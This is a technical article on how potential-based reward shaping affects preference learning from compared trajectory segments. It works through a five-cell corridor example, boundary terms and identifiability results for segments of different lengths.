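# Potential-based reward shaping and the length of compared trajectory segments

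## Rewards, shaping and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving numbers that score what it did. The reward function assigns these numbers. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Researchers often learn the reward function from people instead. A person watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain many such picks.

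Potential-based reward shaping adds bonuses and penalties to a reward function without changing which behaviour is best. Engineers mostly use it to speed up learning. Two reward functions that differ only by such shaping are interchangeable if the only goal is to find the best behaviour. They may still differ as explanations of a person's choices between trajectory segments, depending on how long the segments are.

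### Returns, values and advantages

An agent can move left or right along a row of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. Every move earns a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, cell 4. If the agent moves left from cell 0, it hits a wall and stays put, but still earns −1. The best plan is to always move right.

The cells are the states of this task, and left and right are its actions. A transition (s, a, s') consists of a state, an action and the state that follows, and the reward function R gives each transition a number. In general an action leads to the next state with some probability; in the corridor it always has the same result. A trajectory is a chain of transitions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ:

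G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. The walk from cell 0 to the goal has a return of −4 with γ = 1 and about −3.44 with γ = 0.9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) keeps γ strictly below 1 and uses infinite trajectories, so a terminal state is one that the agent can never leave and where every step has a reward of 0. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) mostly sets γ = 1 and relies on terminal states to keep returns finite. The corridor follows the second convention, with γ = 1 and a reward of 0 at every step after the agent reaches the goal.

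A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s when it follows the policy, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect when it first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and V∗ and Q∗ stand for its two functions. The optimal advantage of an action is the difference between them:

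A∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s)

For the corridor these come out as follows.

| Cell | V∗ | Q∗ of moving right | Q∗ of moving left | Optimal advantage of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | −5 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 | −3 | −5 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 (goal) | 0 | – | – | – |

A step left from cell 2 wastes two moves, the step itself and the step back, while bumping into the wall at cell 0 wastes one. The optimal advantage is never above zero, and it equals zero exactly when the action is optimal. Someone who knows the optimal advantages can therefore pick an optimal policy without knowing V∗, Q∗ or R.

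### Fitting a reward to choices

A segment is n consecutive transitions from a trajectory, so it contains n actions and n + 1 states. Its partial return is the sum of its rewards, discounted if the task has a discount, with nothing added for what comes after the segment.

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time. The agent acts in its environment and trains on the current estimate of the reward. The system takes pairs of segments from the agent's behaviour and shows them as short video clips to a person, who marks one as better, marks both as equally good, or declines to compare them. The system also trains a neural network to estimate the reward by fitting it to all the answers so far.

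The fitting needs a preference model, an assumed rule that links a reward function to the probability of each answer. The usual one is Boltzmann choice over partial returns. Write σ¹ ≻ σ² for "the person prefers segment σ¹ to segment σ²", and G(σ) for the partial return of σ. Then

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp(βG(σ¹)) / (exp(βG(σ¹)) + exp(βG(σ²)))

The positive number β sets how sharply choices follow the scores. A small β means nearly random answers, and a very large one means that the higher score almost always wins. The formula has a simpler form in terms of log-odds:

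log [P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) / P(σ² ≻ σ¹)] = β(G(σ¹) − G(σ²))

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two partial returns. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues fix β at 1. They also leave out discounting, which amounts to assuming that people do not care when in the clip something happens.

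In the corridor, suppose one segment goes from cell 2 to 3 to 4, and the other goes from cell 3 to 4 and then stays at the goal for one step. Their partial returns are −2 and −1. With β = 1, the model predicts that a person picks the second with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 73%.

To fit a reward, the algorithm minimises the cross-entropy between predictions and answers:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ₂ log P(σ² ≻ σ¹)]

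The sum runs over all recorded comparisons. The pair (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person chose the first segment, (0, 1) if they chose the second and (½, ½) for a tie. In the corridor example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the segment with the higher partial return and 1.31 if they pick the other, because the loss is larger for answers that are less probable under the reward function. Minimising this loss is the same as finding the reward function under which the recorded answers are most likely. Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one segment is far better.

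The loss depends only on each segment's total reward. As Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS*, many ways of dividing that total among the steps therefore fit any single comparison equally well. Using this total, the partial return, as the score also assumes that people judge segments by it. They might instead judge by regret, which adds up how far each action falls short of the best one, or by the bootstrapped return, which adds to the partial return the value the judge expects after the segment ends.

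Researchers used short clips mainly to save human time. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, clips lasted 1 to 2 seconds and contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer, so a whole task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Compared with earlier work in which people compared whole trajectories, they gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. They found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, people spent a while working out what they were looking at, so the team chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) give the same reasons and add the example of autonomous driving, where nobody could sensibly compare drives that last for hours.

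*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead uses full trajectories that begin and end in the same state, on the ground that partial return predicts human judgements of short segments badly. This makes it harder to work out which steps in a long trajectory earned the preference (credit assignment).

In the 2017 set-up, Christiano and colleagues could not reset their environments to a chosen state, so the two segments in a pair generally began in different states, which matters a good deal for shaping. They note that the different starting states make the answers harder to interpret, but report that the method still worked.

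### Why shaping leaves the optimal policy alone

Suppose an engineer wants the corridor agent to find the goal sooner and gives it a bonus of 3 for every move to the right. A right move now earns 2 and a left move still earns −1. An agent that shuttles between cells 1 and 2 gains 1 on every round trip forever, so it earns more than one that walks to the goal and stops. This has also happened in practice. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm on an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

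The repair is to charge for the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward of each transition:

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

In the corridor, the potential Φ(s) = 3(s − 4) rises from −12 at cell 0 to 0 at the goal. Shaping adds 3 to the reward for every right move and subtracts 3 for every left move between cells, so it adds nothing over a round trip. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is optimal under the shaped reward R' exactly when it is optimal under the original reward R.

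The proof takes a few lines, which Klassen sets out. It starts from the Bellman equation, which splits an optimal return into the next reward and the best that can follow it:

Q∗(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q∗(s', a')]

Here E is the average over possible next states s', and the maximum runs over next actions a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the average add γΦ(s') and take it away again:

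Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q∗(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

The first three terms inside the average are the shaped reward R'. So the function Q∗ − Φ solves the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and because that equation has only one solution, Q∗ − Φ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped task. Taking the best action on each side shows that V∗ becomes V∗ − Φ. The advantage is the difference between the two, so Φ(s) drops out:

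(Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s)) − (V∗(s) − Φ(s)) = A∗(s, a)

In the corridor, for example, the potential above raises the value of cell 2 from −2 to 4. The Q-value of stepping left from that cell rises from −4 to 2, so the advantage of the step is still −2.

MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) proves the same shift in V for any policy. If the reward consists of shaping alone, every policy has the value −Φ(s) in state s, so every policy is optimal. Skalse and colleagues add that shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, the average of −Φ over the starting states, and so preserves the whole ranking of policies.

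The potential of a terminal state must be 0. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why with an example that has two end states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a preceding state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first end state whenever γ exceeds 10/99, even though it gives the lower reward. Normally the next step subtracts the potential that the last one added, but no step follows a terminal state. The same problem arises when an engineer stops episodes after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in.

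Shaping does change the course of learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a standard learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that receives the plain rewards and starts with Φ added to its initial Q-values. The potential is in effect a first guess at each state's value, and the ideal guess is V∗. In a deterministic task like the corridor, using V∗ as the potential makes each transition's shaped reward equal to the action's optimal advantage: 0 for each move to the right, −1 for bumping into the wall and −2 for any other move to the left.

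### Identification up to a class of changes

Even unlimited data may not single out one reward function. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes the reward functions that remain as a set of equally plausible candidates. Skalse and colleagues formalize this by treating a data source as a function f that maps a reward function to everything unlimited data from that source would reveal. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and no learner can tell the members of a group apart using that data. A source identifies the reward up to a class of transformations when two reward functions are in the same group if and only if some transformation in the class turns one into the other.

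Such ambiguity can be harmless. Let g(R) stand for whatever the engineer wants to compute from the learned reward, such as its set of optimal policies. If all rewards in the same group have the same g, it makes no difference which of them the learner finds. Suppose the data consist only of the best move in each cell of the corridor. Rewards of −1 and −2 per move then share a group, and either will do for walking the corridor. Now suppose a door opens from cell 0 straight to the goal, and using it gives a reward of −6 in both cases. The agent should walk under the first reward, for a total of −4, but take the door under the second, where walking totals −8. The ambiguity is now harmful because the learned reward is being used for a different task, even though the grouping is unchanged.

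Rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping are called shaping-equivalent. Confusing them is harmless when the reward is used to choose a policy in a fixed environment, but they can train agents at different speeds. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave agents on a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential V∗. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 converged quickly, while those whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 had still not settled after 100,000 training steps.

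The assumption of "unlimited data" includes two further conditions. First, the answers must come from the assumed preference model, which Skalse and colleagues concede is unlikely to hold perfectly. Second, the comparisons must cover the behaviour in question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that pairwise choices identify differences in reward only where there are comparisons to learn from.

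In one clip from the corridor, the agent walks from cell 1 to 2 to 3, and in another it walks from 3 to 2 to 1. Under the plain reward both clips have a partial return of −2, so the Boltzmann choice model predicts an even split. Knox and colleagues open with a very similar pair, and suspect that their readers will prefer the clip in which the agent makes progress. Under the reward shaped with Φ = V∗, the partial returns are 0 and −4, and with β = 1 the model predicts that about 98% of choices go to the clip in which the agent moves toward the goal. Both rewards have the same optimal policy. Comparing complete episodes does not reveal the difference between them, because under either reward the return of a straight walk from cell 0 is 2 higher than that of a walk with one step back.

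If comparing short segments separates rewards that are equivalent for choosing a policy, this could help or hinder learning. A learner that picks up a helpful potential along with the reward may train faster. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that people tended to favour any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent that learned from them outperformed one trained on the game's own score. But fitting the reward would also mean estimating a potential that does not affect the optimal policy, using answers from people who may not judge segments by adding up rewards. Segment length should matter to both effects, and Skalse and colleagues left the effect of a minimum or maximum length to future work.

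## What shaping adds to the return of a segment

In the corridor, shaping with Φ = V∗ turned an even split between two short clips into a near-certain choice but did not change the comparison between two complete walks from cell 0. Both results come from how shaping terms add up along a segment.

### Only the first and last states remain

Over a segment of three transitions through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted shaping terms add up to

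[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The opening transition adds γΦ(s₁), and the next one takes γΦ(s₁) away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and it collapses in the same way at any length. If G is the partial return under the original reward and G' the partial return under the shaped one, then for a segment σ of n transitions

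G'(σ) = G(σ) + γⁿΦ(last) − Φ(first)

Skalse and colleagues state this in a lemma on how shaping affects returns, values and advantages. The two added terms are the boundary terms. The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so shaping adds the same amount to all segments with the same length, first state and last state, whatever the agent did in between.

In the corridor, γ = 1, and setting Φ = V∗ gives cells 0 to 4 potentials of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. The boundary terms of the segment 0→1→2 add up to −2 − (−4) = 2. With this potential, their sum is the number of cells the agent has moved closer to the goal.

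The cancellation only works if the partial return uses the same discount as the shaping. Christiano and colleagues add up the rewards in a clip without discounting, so the two don't match when the shaping has a discount below 1. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), which studies shaping for an agent that navigates with a limited view, splits each shaping reward into Φ(s') − Φ(s) and a remainder, −(1 − γ)Φ(s'). In an undiscounted sum, the differences telescope as before, but the remainders accumulate, one for every state after the first. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 324 steps, they can add up to 3.24 times the largest potential. In the corridor with the same potentials and γ = 0.9, the remainders add up to 0.7 for the segment 1→0→1 and 0.5 for 1→2→1, although both begin and end in cell 1. Undiscounted comparisons can therefore give some information about potentials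 in the middle of a segment. The formulas below assume that the two discounts match.

### What enters a comparison

Under Boltzmann choice, only the difference between two partial returns matters. For two segments of equal length, shaping changes this difference by

γⁿ[Φ(last₁) − Φ(last₂)] − [Φ(first₁) − Φ(first₂)]

This is the pairwise boundary term. Shaping shifts the log-odds of the choice by β times this term. If the term is zero, the original and shaped rewards predict the same probability, so no number of answers to that comparison can distinguish them.

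For example, the segments 0→1→2 and 2→1→0 have equal plain returns, but their boundary terms are 2 and −2. With β = 1, shaping therefore raises the log-odds in favour of the first segment, which moves toward the goal, from 0 to 4. This corresponds to an increase in probability from 50% to 98%.

The table gives this pair and five others, again with γ = 1 and β = 1. A 0→0 step is a bump into the wall, and a 4→4 step is spent at the goal.

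| Segment A | Segment B | In common | Partial returns (A, B) | Boundary terms (A, B) | Shaped partial returns (A, B) | Chance that A wins, plain → shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→2 | 2→1→0 | neither end | −2, −2 | 2, −2 | 0, −4 | 50% → 98% |
| 1→2→3 | 1→0→1 | first state | −2, −2 | 2, 0 | 0, −2 | 50% → 88% |
| 0→0→1 | 3→2→1 | last state | −2, −2 | 1, −2 | −1, −4 | 50% → 95% |
| 2→3→4 | 3→4→4 | terminal last state | −2, −1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 27% → 50% |
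| 1→0→1 | 1→2→1 | both ends | −2, −2 | 0, 0 | −2, −2 | 50% → 50% |
| 0→1→2 | 1→2→3 | neither end | −2, −2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 50% → 50% |

If two segments begin in the same state, the amounts that shaping adds to their returns differ by γⁿ[Φ(last₁) − Φ(last₂)]. Resetting the agent to a fixed starting state before each segment is therefore not enough to remove the effect of shaping from the comparison, because the segments can still end in different states.

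If the two segments end in the same state, only −[Φ(first₁) − Φ(first₂)] remains of the difference in shaping, and it favours the segment that began at the lower potential. In the table, both 0→0→1 and 3→2→1 end in cell 1. The shaped reward predicts that 95% of choices go to 0→0→1, where the agent began at the far end and wasted a move on the wall, because that agent finished closer to the goal than it began. The starting-potential term has no factor of γⁿ, so discounting does not weaken it in longer segments.

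The same expression remains if both segments end in terminal states, even different ones, since every terminal state has a potential of 0. In the pair 2→3→4 and 3→4→4, the second segment has a higher plain reward because it takes one fewer move. Under the shaped reward both segments score 0, because neither contains a wrong move.

Shaping cancels for every potential if two segments of equal length share the same first and last states. The setting of *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on automated chip design, comes close to this because every trajectory starts from an empty layout. The shaping correction therefore depends only on the finished layout, and two ways of arriving at the same layout receive the same correction. The full trajectories that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares also share the same first and last states, so shaping cancels there too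 if they are equally long or γ = 1.

The segments in the last row of the table, 0→1→2 and 1→2→3, start and end in different cells. Shaping adds the same amount to both because each brings the agent two cells closer to the goal and this potential rises evenly along the corridor. If the potential rose unevenly, the two amounts could differ.

### Loops and very long segments

When γ = 1, shaping adds nothing to the return of a segment that ends in the state where it began, because the boundary terms cancel. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that this does not apply to each step. Single transitions on the loop can still have positive shaping rewards, and a clip that shows only part of the loop will include some of them.

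When γ is below 1, shaping adds −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(first) even over a full loop. With the corridor's potentials and γ = 0.9, the loop 2→1→2 gains 0.38 from shaping, but an agent that repeats it forever collects only 0.38 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 2 in total, the same as an agent that walks straight from cell 2 to the goal. Bahrpeyma makes the general point that no policy can raise its shaped return by looping.

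However, a comparison of clips counts only one loop. Shaping adds 0.76 to the return of the loop 0→1→0 and 0.19 to that of the loop 3→2→3, while the unshaped partial return is −1.9 for both. With β = 1, the shaped reward predicts that 64% of choices go to the loop at the far end of the corridor. The engineer chose this potential to draw the agent toward the goal, but here the shaping favours the loop further from it.

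When γ is below 1, Φ(last) gets less weight as the segment gets longer. With γ = 0.9, its weight γⁿ is 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.005 after 50. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the two conditions for the term γⁿΦ(last) to vanish in the limit: γ must be below 1 and the potential must be bounded, as it always is when there are finitely many states. The shaped return of an infinite trajectory is then G − Φ(first). If γ = 1, extra length alone does not shrink the term, which is 0 only if the segment ends in a terminal state or another state with a potential of 0.

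### Complete trajectories with different starts

Neither a terminal state nor infinite length removes −Φ(first). Complete trajectories therefore hide shaping only if their first states have equal potential.

The two walks from cell 0, one straight and one of six moves with a step back, meet this condition. If the straight walk ends with two extra steps at the goal, which have zero reward with or without shaping, both segments have six steps. Shaping adds 4 to both returns, changing them from −4 and −6 to 0 and −2. With β = 1, the predicted split is 88/12 under both rewards.

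Shaping can reverse the order of two complete episodes. An episode that starts in cell 3, steps back to cell 2 and then goes to the goal has a return of −3. If it replaces the six-move walk in the comparison with the straight walk from cell 0, the plain reward predicts that 73% of choices will favor it, because it is one move shorter. Shaping adds 4 to the return of the straight walk but only 1 to that of the episode from cell 3. The returns become 0 and −2, and the shaped reward predicts that 88% of choices will favor the straight walk.

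*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves a related result for probability distributions over infinite trajectories. Shaping preserves their ranking by expected return if and only if they all have the same distribution of starting states. The paper needs this result because its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences, should not change when an engineer adds harmless shaping.

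Shaping can cancel in a comparison of average returns even when it does not cancel between two single trajectories. Suppose every episode in the corridor starts in cell 0 or cell 3, with equal probability. Shaping then adds an average of 2.5 to the return of any policy that reaches the goal, so it cancels when someone compares two such policies by their average return. But a person who watches one episode from each policy will often see one start in cell 0 and the other in cell 3, and the shaping does not cancel for that pair. Skalse and colleagues therefore single out potentials that have the same value k in every initial state, which they call k-initial. These potentials are central to what unlimited comparisons can identify.

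### What a zero at the end does to short segments

Requiring terminal states to have a potential of 0 protects the optimal policy, because the final transition then cancels whatever potential has built up, taking back any gain and making up any loss. Grześ had earlier tried setting the shaping reward of the final transition to zero instead, but the sum then ends with the term γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁), which still depends on where the agent was just before the end.

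This correction can be large, and a single transition receives all of it. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or steps into lava. One potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by a fixed distance D, except that it is zero where an episode ends. Halfway to the goal, a step forward receives a shaping reward of at most 0.12, but a step into lava receives 0.5. Shaping therefore favours the lava when single steps are compared, but not over complete episodes, where death and success both receive a total of 1 from shaping and differ only in the task's own reward.

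For the same reason, the overall level of a potential can affect how two segments compare. Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the return of every complete episode by −c, which cancels between any two of them. The partial returns of two n-step segments that both end before a terminal state each change by −c(1 − γⁿ), which also cancels. But if only one of the two reaches a terminal state, the gap between their returns shifts by γⁿc in favour of the unfinished segment.

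With c = 10, the corridor's potentials become 6, 7, 8, 9 and 0. Before the change, the segments 1→2→3 and 2→3→4 both had a shaped partial return of 0. Afterwards 1→2→3 still has 0, but 2→3→4, which reaches the goal, has −10. The shaped reward therefore predicts that almost everyone prefers the segment that doesn't reach the goal, even though the optimal policy is still to walk there. An engineer might realistically make such a shift, since Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective in deep reinforcement learning.

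### Episodes that a time limit cuts off

Many experiments stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning tasks, calls this truncation and distinguishes it from termination, which depends on the state the agent has reached. There are no more rewards to earn after termination, whereas a truncated agent could have carried on.

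A truncated episode is therefore a segment that begins in an initial state. Its last state can have any potential, so γⁿΦ(last) stays in the return. For example, two corridor agents each get three moves from cell 0. One walks 0→1→2→3 and the other bumps into the wall three times. Both have a plain return of −3, but their shaped returns are 0 and −3, and with β = 1 the shaped reward predicts that 95% of choices go to the agent that walks. Comparing the two runs still reveals the shaping, even though both start in the same cell and run to the step limit. The size of the effect depends on the discount and the limit. With γ = 0.99 and the navigation task's limit of 324 steps, γⁿΦ(last) is at most about 4% of the largest potential, whereas with γ = 1 the last state's potential is not discounted at all.

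Truncation can also change which policy is best. In the three-move corridor, all behaviour is equally good under the plain reward, but only walking right is optimal under the shaped reward. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) uses this effect on purpose. In its tasks, the only reward comes from reaching a goal, so all runs that fall short have the same return, however close they came. The method leaves the potential in place at the end of a run, so runs that end nearer the goal have a higher return. To recover the optimal policy for the plain reward, it trains two learners on the same experience. One receives the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, and the other receives the plain rewards and supplies the final policy.

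Grześ recommends setting the potential to 0 wherever a particular run stops, while the same state keeps its usual potential in runs that pass through it. In the three-move example, the last step into cell 3 then receives a shaping reward of 2 instead of 1, and the last bump into the wall receives 4 instead of 0. Shaping therefore adds 4 to both returns, and the split goes back to 50/50. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) observes that the potential has in effect become time-dependent. Because the same bump earns different amounts at different times, a reward model that receives only the state, the action and the next state cannot represent the shaped reward.

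Whether the potential should be 0 at the cut-off depends on what the time limit is for. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that if the limit is part of the task, the state should include the remaining time. A state with no time left is then terminal and has a potential of 0, so ordinary shaping is safe. Agents that know the remaining time can learn quite different behaviour. For example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward in its last moments, because falling over no longer reduced its return.

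If the limit is there only to give the agent varied experience in training, the cut-off state is an ordinary state with an ordinary potential. Pardo and colleagues then have the learner add the discounted estimate of that state's value to the rewards it has collected. With this correction, the hopping robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. The correction also cancels the leftover shaping term, because shaping lowers the value of the last state by Φ(last) and the added value therefore contributes −γⁿΦ(last). Only −Φ(first) remains.

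A comparison of partial returns includes no such estimate. If most of the "complete" episodes in a dataset ended because time ran out, the boundary term at the last state remains, and comparing these episodes gives the same kind of information about the potential as comparing any other long segments.

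## What unlimited noisy comparisons identify at each segment length

A single pair of clips can show that shaping changes a predicted choice, but it doesn't show how much of the reward function a learner could recover from unlimited human judgments of every pair of a given kind.

Under Boltzmann choice, repeating a comparison endlessly reveals the exact probability of each answer. If the learner knows β, as the derivations below assume, dividing the log-odds by β gives the exact difference between the two partial returns. A change to the reward function is then undetectable if and only if it preserves all of these differences. A learner who does not know β can recover the differences only up to a positive factor.

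### Segments of every length

Skalse and colleagues work this out for two kinds of data. Their Theorem 3.8 covers comparisons between all possible segments, of any length and starting state. A transition is possible if it has positive probability in the environment, and a segment is possible if all its transitions are. According to the theorem, these comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Only the rewards of impossible transitions, such as a jump from cell 0 to cell 3 of the corridor, remain undetermined, because no possible segment contains them.

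The proof compares a single transition with a segment of length zero, which consists of one state and no actions and so has a return of 0. The difference between the two returns is just the reward of the transition:

R(s, a, s') = (1/β) × log-odds that the transition beats the empty segment

In the corridor with β = 1, the predicted probability of choosing a step to the right over no step is 27% under the plain reward of −1. With Φ = V∗, the same step earns 0 and the probability is 50%. Repeating this one comparison enough times is therefore sufficient to tell the two rewards apart.

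Skalse and colleagues attribute the strength of the result to the flexibility of the permitted comparisons, but the learner does not need the empty segment, which nobody shows people in practice. If a segment has n + 1 transitions, removing the last one lowers its return by γⁿ times the last reward. Data that mix lengths n and n + 1 therefore identify the reward of every transition that can follow a path of n others.

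The result depends more on the noise. Under Boltzmann choice, people make more mistakes when two returns are close, so the error rate measures the gap between them. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other types of decision noise do not have this property. If people never made mistakes, their answers would reveal only the order of the returns.

### Complete trajectories from the initial states

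By Theorem 3.9, comparisons between complete trajectories that begin in initial states determine the reward only up to shaping whose potential has the same value k in every initial state. These comparisons also do not constrain the reward of unreachable transitions, which no trajectory from an initial state can contain.

Comparing every other trajectory with one fixed reference trajectory gives all the returns up to a single unknown constant. Two reward functions R and R' therefore predict the same choices exactly when the return under R exceeds the return under R' by the same number k on every trajectory.

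Now consider a state s that the agent reaches after some steps. The excess over the whole trajectory is k, and the excess on the way to s is already settled. The excess on the remainder must then be the same number however the agent carries on, and this number can be called Φ(s). A transition from s to s' splits that remainder into one reward and a shorter remainder:

Φ(s) = R(s, a, s') − R'(s, a, s') + γΦ(s')

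Rearranging gives R' = R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is potential-based shaping. Φ is k in an initial state because the remainder is the whole trajectory. Φ is 0 in a terminal state because there are no later rewards that could differ.

The condition on initial states still allows many potentials. Suppose that corridor episodes start in cell 0 or cell 3. Giving cells 0 to 4 the potentials 5, −20, 8, 5 and 0 changes the return of every complete episode by −5, so comparisons of complete episodes cannot detect this potential, whatever the values in cells 1 and 2. They can detect the potential V∗, because it differs between the two starting cells.

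It also matters which trajectories the labellers compare. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two rewards trajectory equivalent if they agree on all return differences between trajectories with the same initial state. If the two complete trajectories in every pair start in the same state, the data identify the reward only up to this equivalence. The potentials of the initial states can then differ freely, and the data don't identify V∗ even with two starting cells.

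At the other extreme, the task has no terminal states, an episode can begin in any state, and trajectories are compared across all starting states. The comparisons then fail to detect shaping only if the potential has the same value k in every state. As Skalse and colleagues note, such a potential adds the constant (γ − 1)k to every reward. The trajectories are infinite in both cases, but widening the set of starting states removes nearly all the ambiguity.

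### One fixed length, starting anywhere

Real datasets usually fall between the cases these theorems cover, because all clips have the same length and begin wherever the agent happened to be. Skalse and colleagues left restrictions on length as an open question, and later work has addressed other questions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the framework for data that consist of an agent's policy, and ask how wrong a model of behaviour can be before it degrades the inferred reward. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) allows segments of unequal length but scores them by the bootstrapped return. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, compare only full-horizon trajectories.

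Suppose choices depend on partial returns, and two reward functions predict the same choice probabilities for every pair of possible segments with n transitions, wherever the segments begin. Let D(e) be the difference between the rewards the two functions assign to transition e. Then the discounted sum of D must be the same number c for every segment of length n.

Take any path of n + 1 transitions e₀, e₁, …, eₙ. It contains two segments of length n, one of which begins one step after the other:

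D(e₀) + γD(e₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹D(eₙ₋₁) = c

D(e₁) + γD(e₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹D(eₙ) = c

Multiply the lower line by γ and subtract it from the upper one. Everything in the middle cancels, which leaves

D(e₀) = c(1 − γ) + γⁿD(eₙ)

If γ is below 1, this forces D to be constant. Write d for the number c(1 − γ)/(1 − γⁿ), which solves the equation when D is the same everywhere. Subtracting d from both sides gives

D(e₀) − d = γⁿ(D(eₙ) − d)

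So on each transition, the difference between the two rewards is γⁿ times as far from d as it is on a transition n steps later. The largest of these distances is therefore γⁿ times another that is no larger. Since γⁿ < 1, the largest distance must be 0, and the two rewards differ only by the constant d.

The argument requires that there are finitely many transitions and that the agent can always take another step. Both conditions hold in the setting of Skalse and colleagues. The agent need not be able to reach every state from every other, because labellers can compare segments from separate parts of the environment.

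Comparisons of segments of any fixed length can thus distinguish shaping-equivalent rewards up to a constant offset. Longer segments do not make shaping harder to identify in principle, because the first state's potential keeps its full weight. The number of comparisons a learner needs in practice depends on how far apart the predicted probabilities are.

A constant offset does not change the best policy in a task that never ends, but it can when episodes differ in length. Certain kinds of segment pairs can reduce this ambiguity, and in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), adding such pairs to the data led to near-optimal behaviour more often. Segments that continue past the end of an episode remove the ambiguity completely, because both reward functions give 0 to every step at a terminal state, so D is 0 there and d must be 0.

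### When undiscounted segments hide a potential

With γ = 1, the equation becomes D(e₀) = D(eₙ), so the disagreement between two rewards must repeat every n steps along any path but need not be constant. This case applies when people judge clips without discounting, whatever discount the agent uses in training.

For example, suppose a shuttle can only run back and forth between two stops, A and B, and each trip earns a reward of 1. An engineer adds shaping with potentials of 0 at A and 1 at B, so a trip from A to B earns 2 and a trip back earns 0. There are only two segments of each length, one starting at each stop.

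A segment of even length has equally many trips in each direction and ends where it began. Shaping therefore adds nothing to the return of either segment, and the shaped reward predicts a 50/50 split. A segment of odd length has one more trip in its first direction than in the other. The shaped return is then 2 higher for the segment that starts at A, and with β = 1 that segment's predicted share of choices is 88%. The table gives this share under the shaped reward. Under the plain reward it is always 50%.

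| Segment length | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 87% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 88% | 85% |
| 4 | 50% | 59% |
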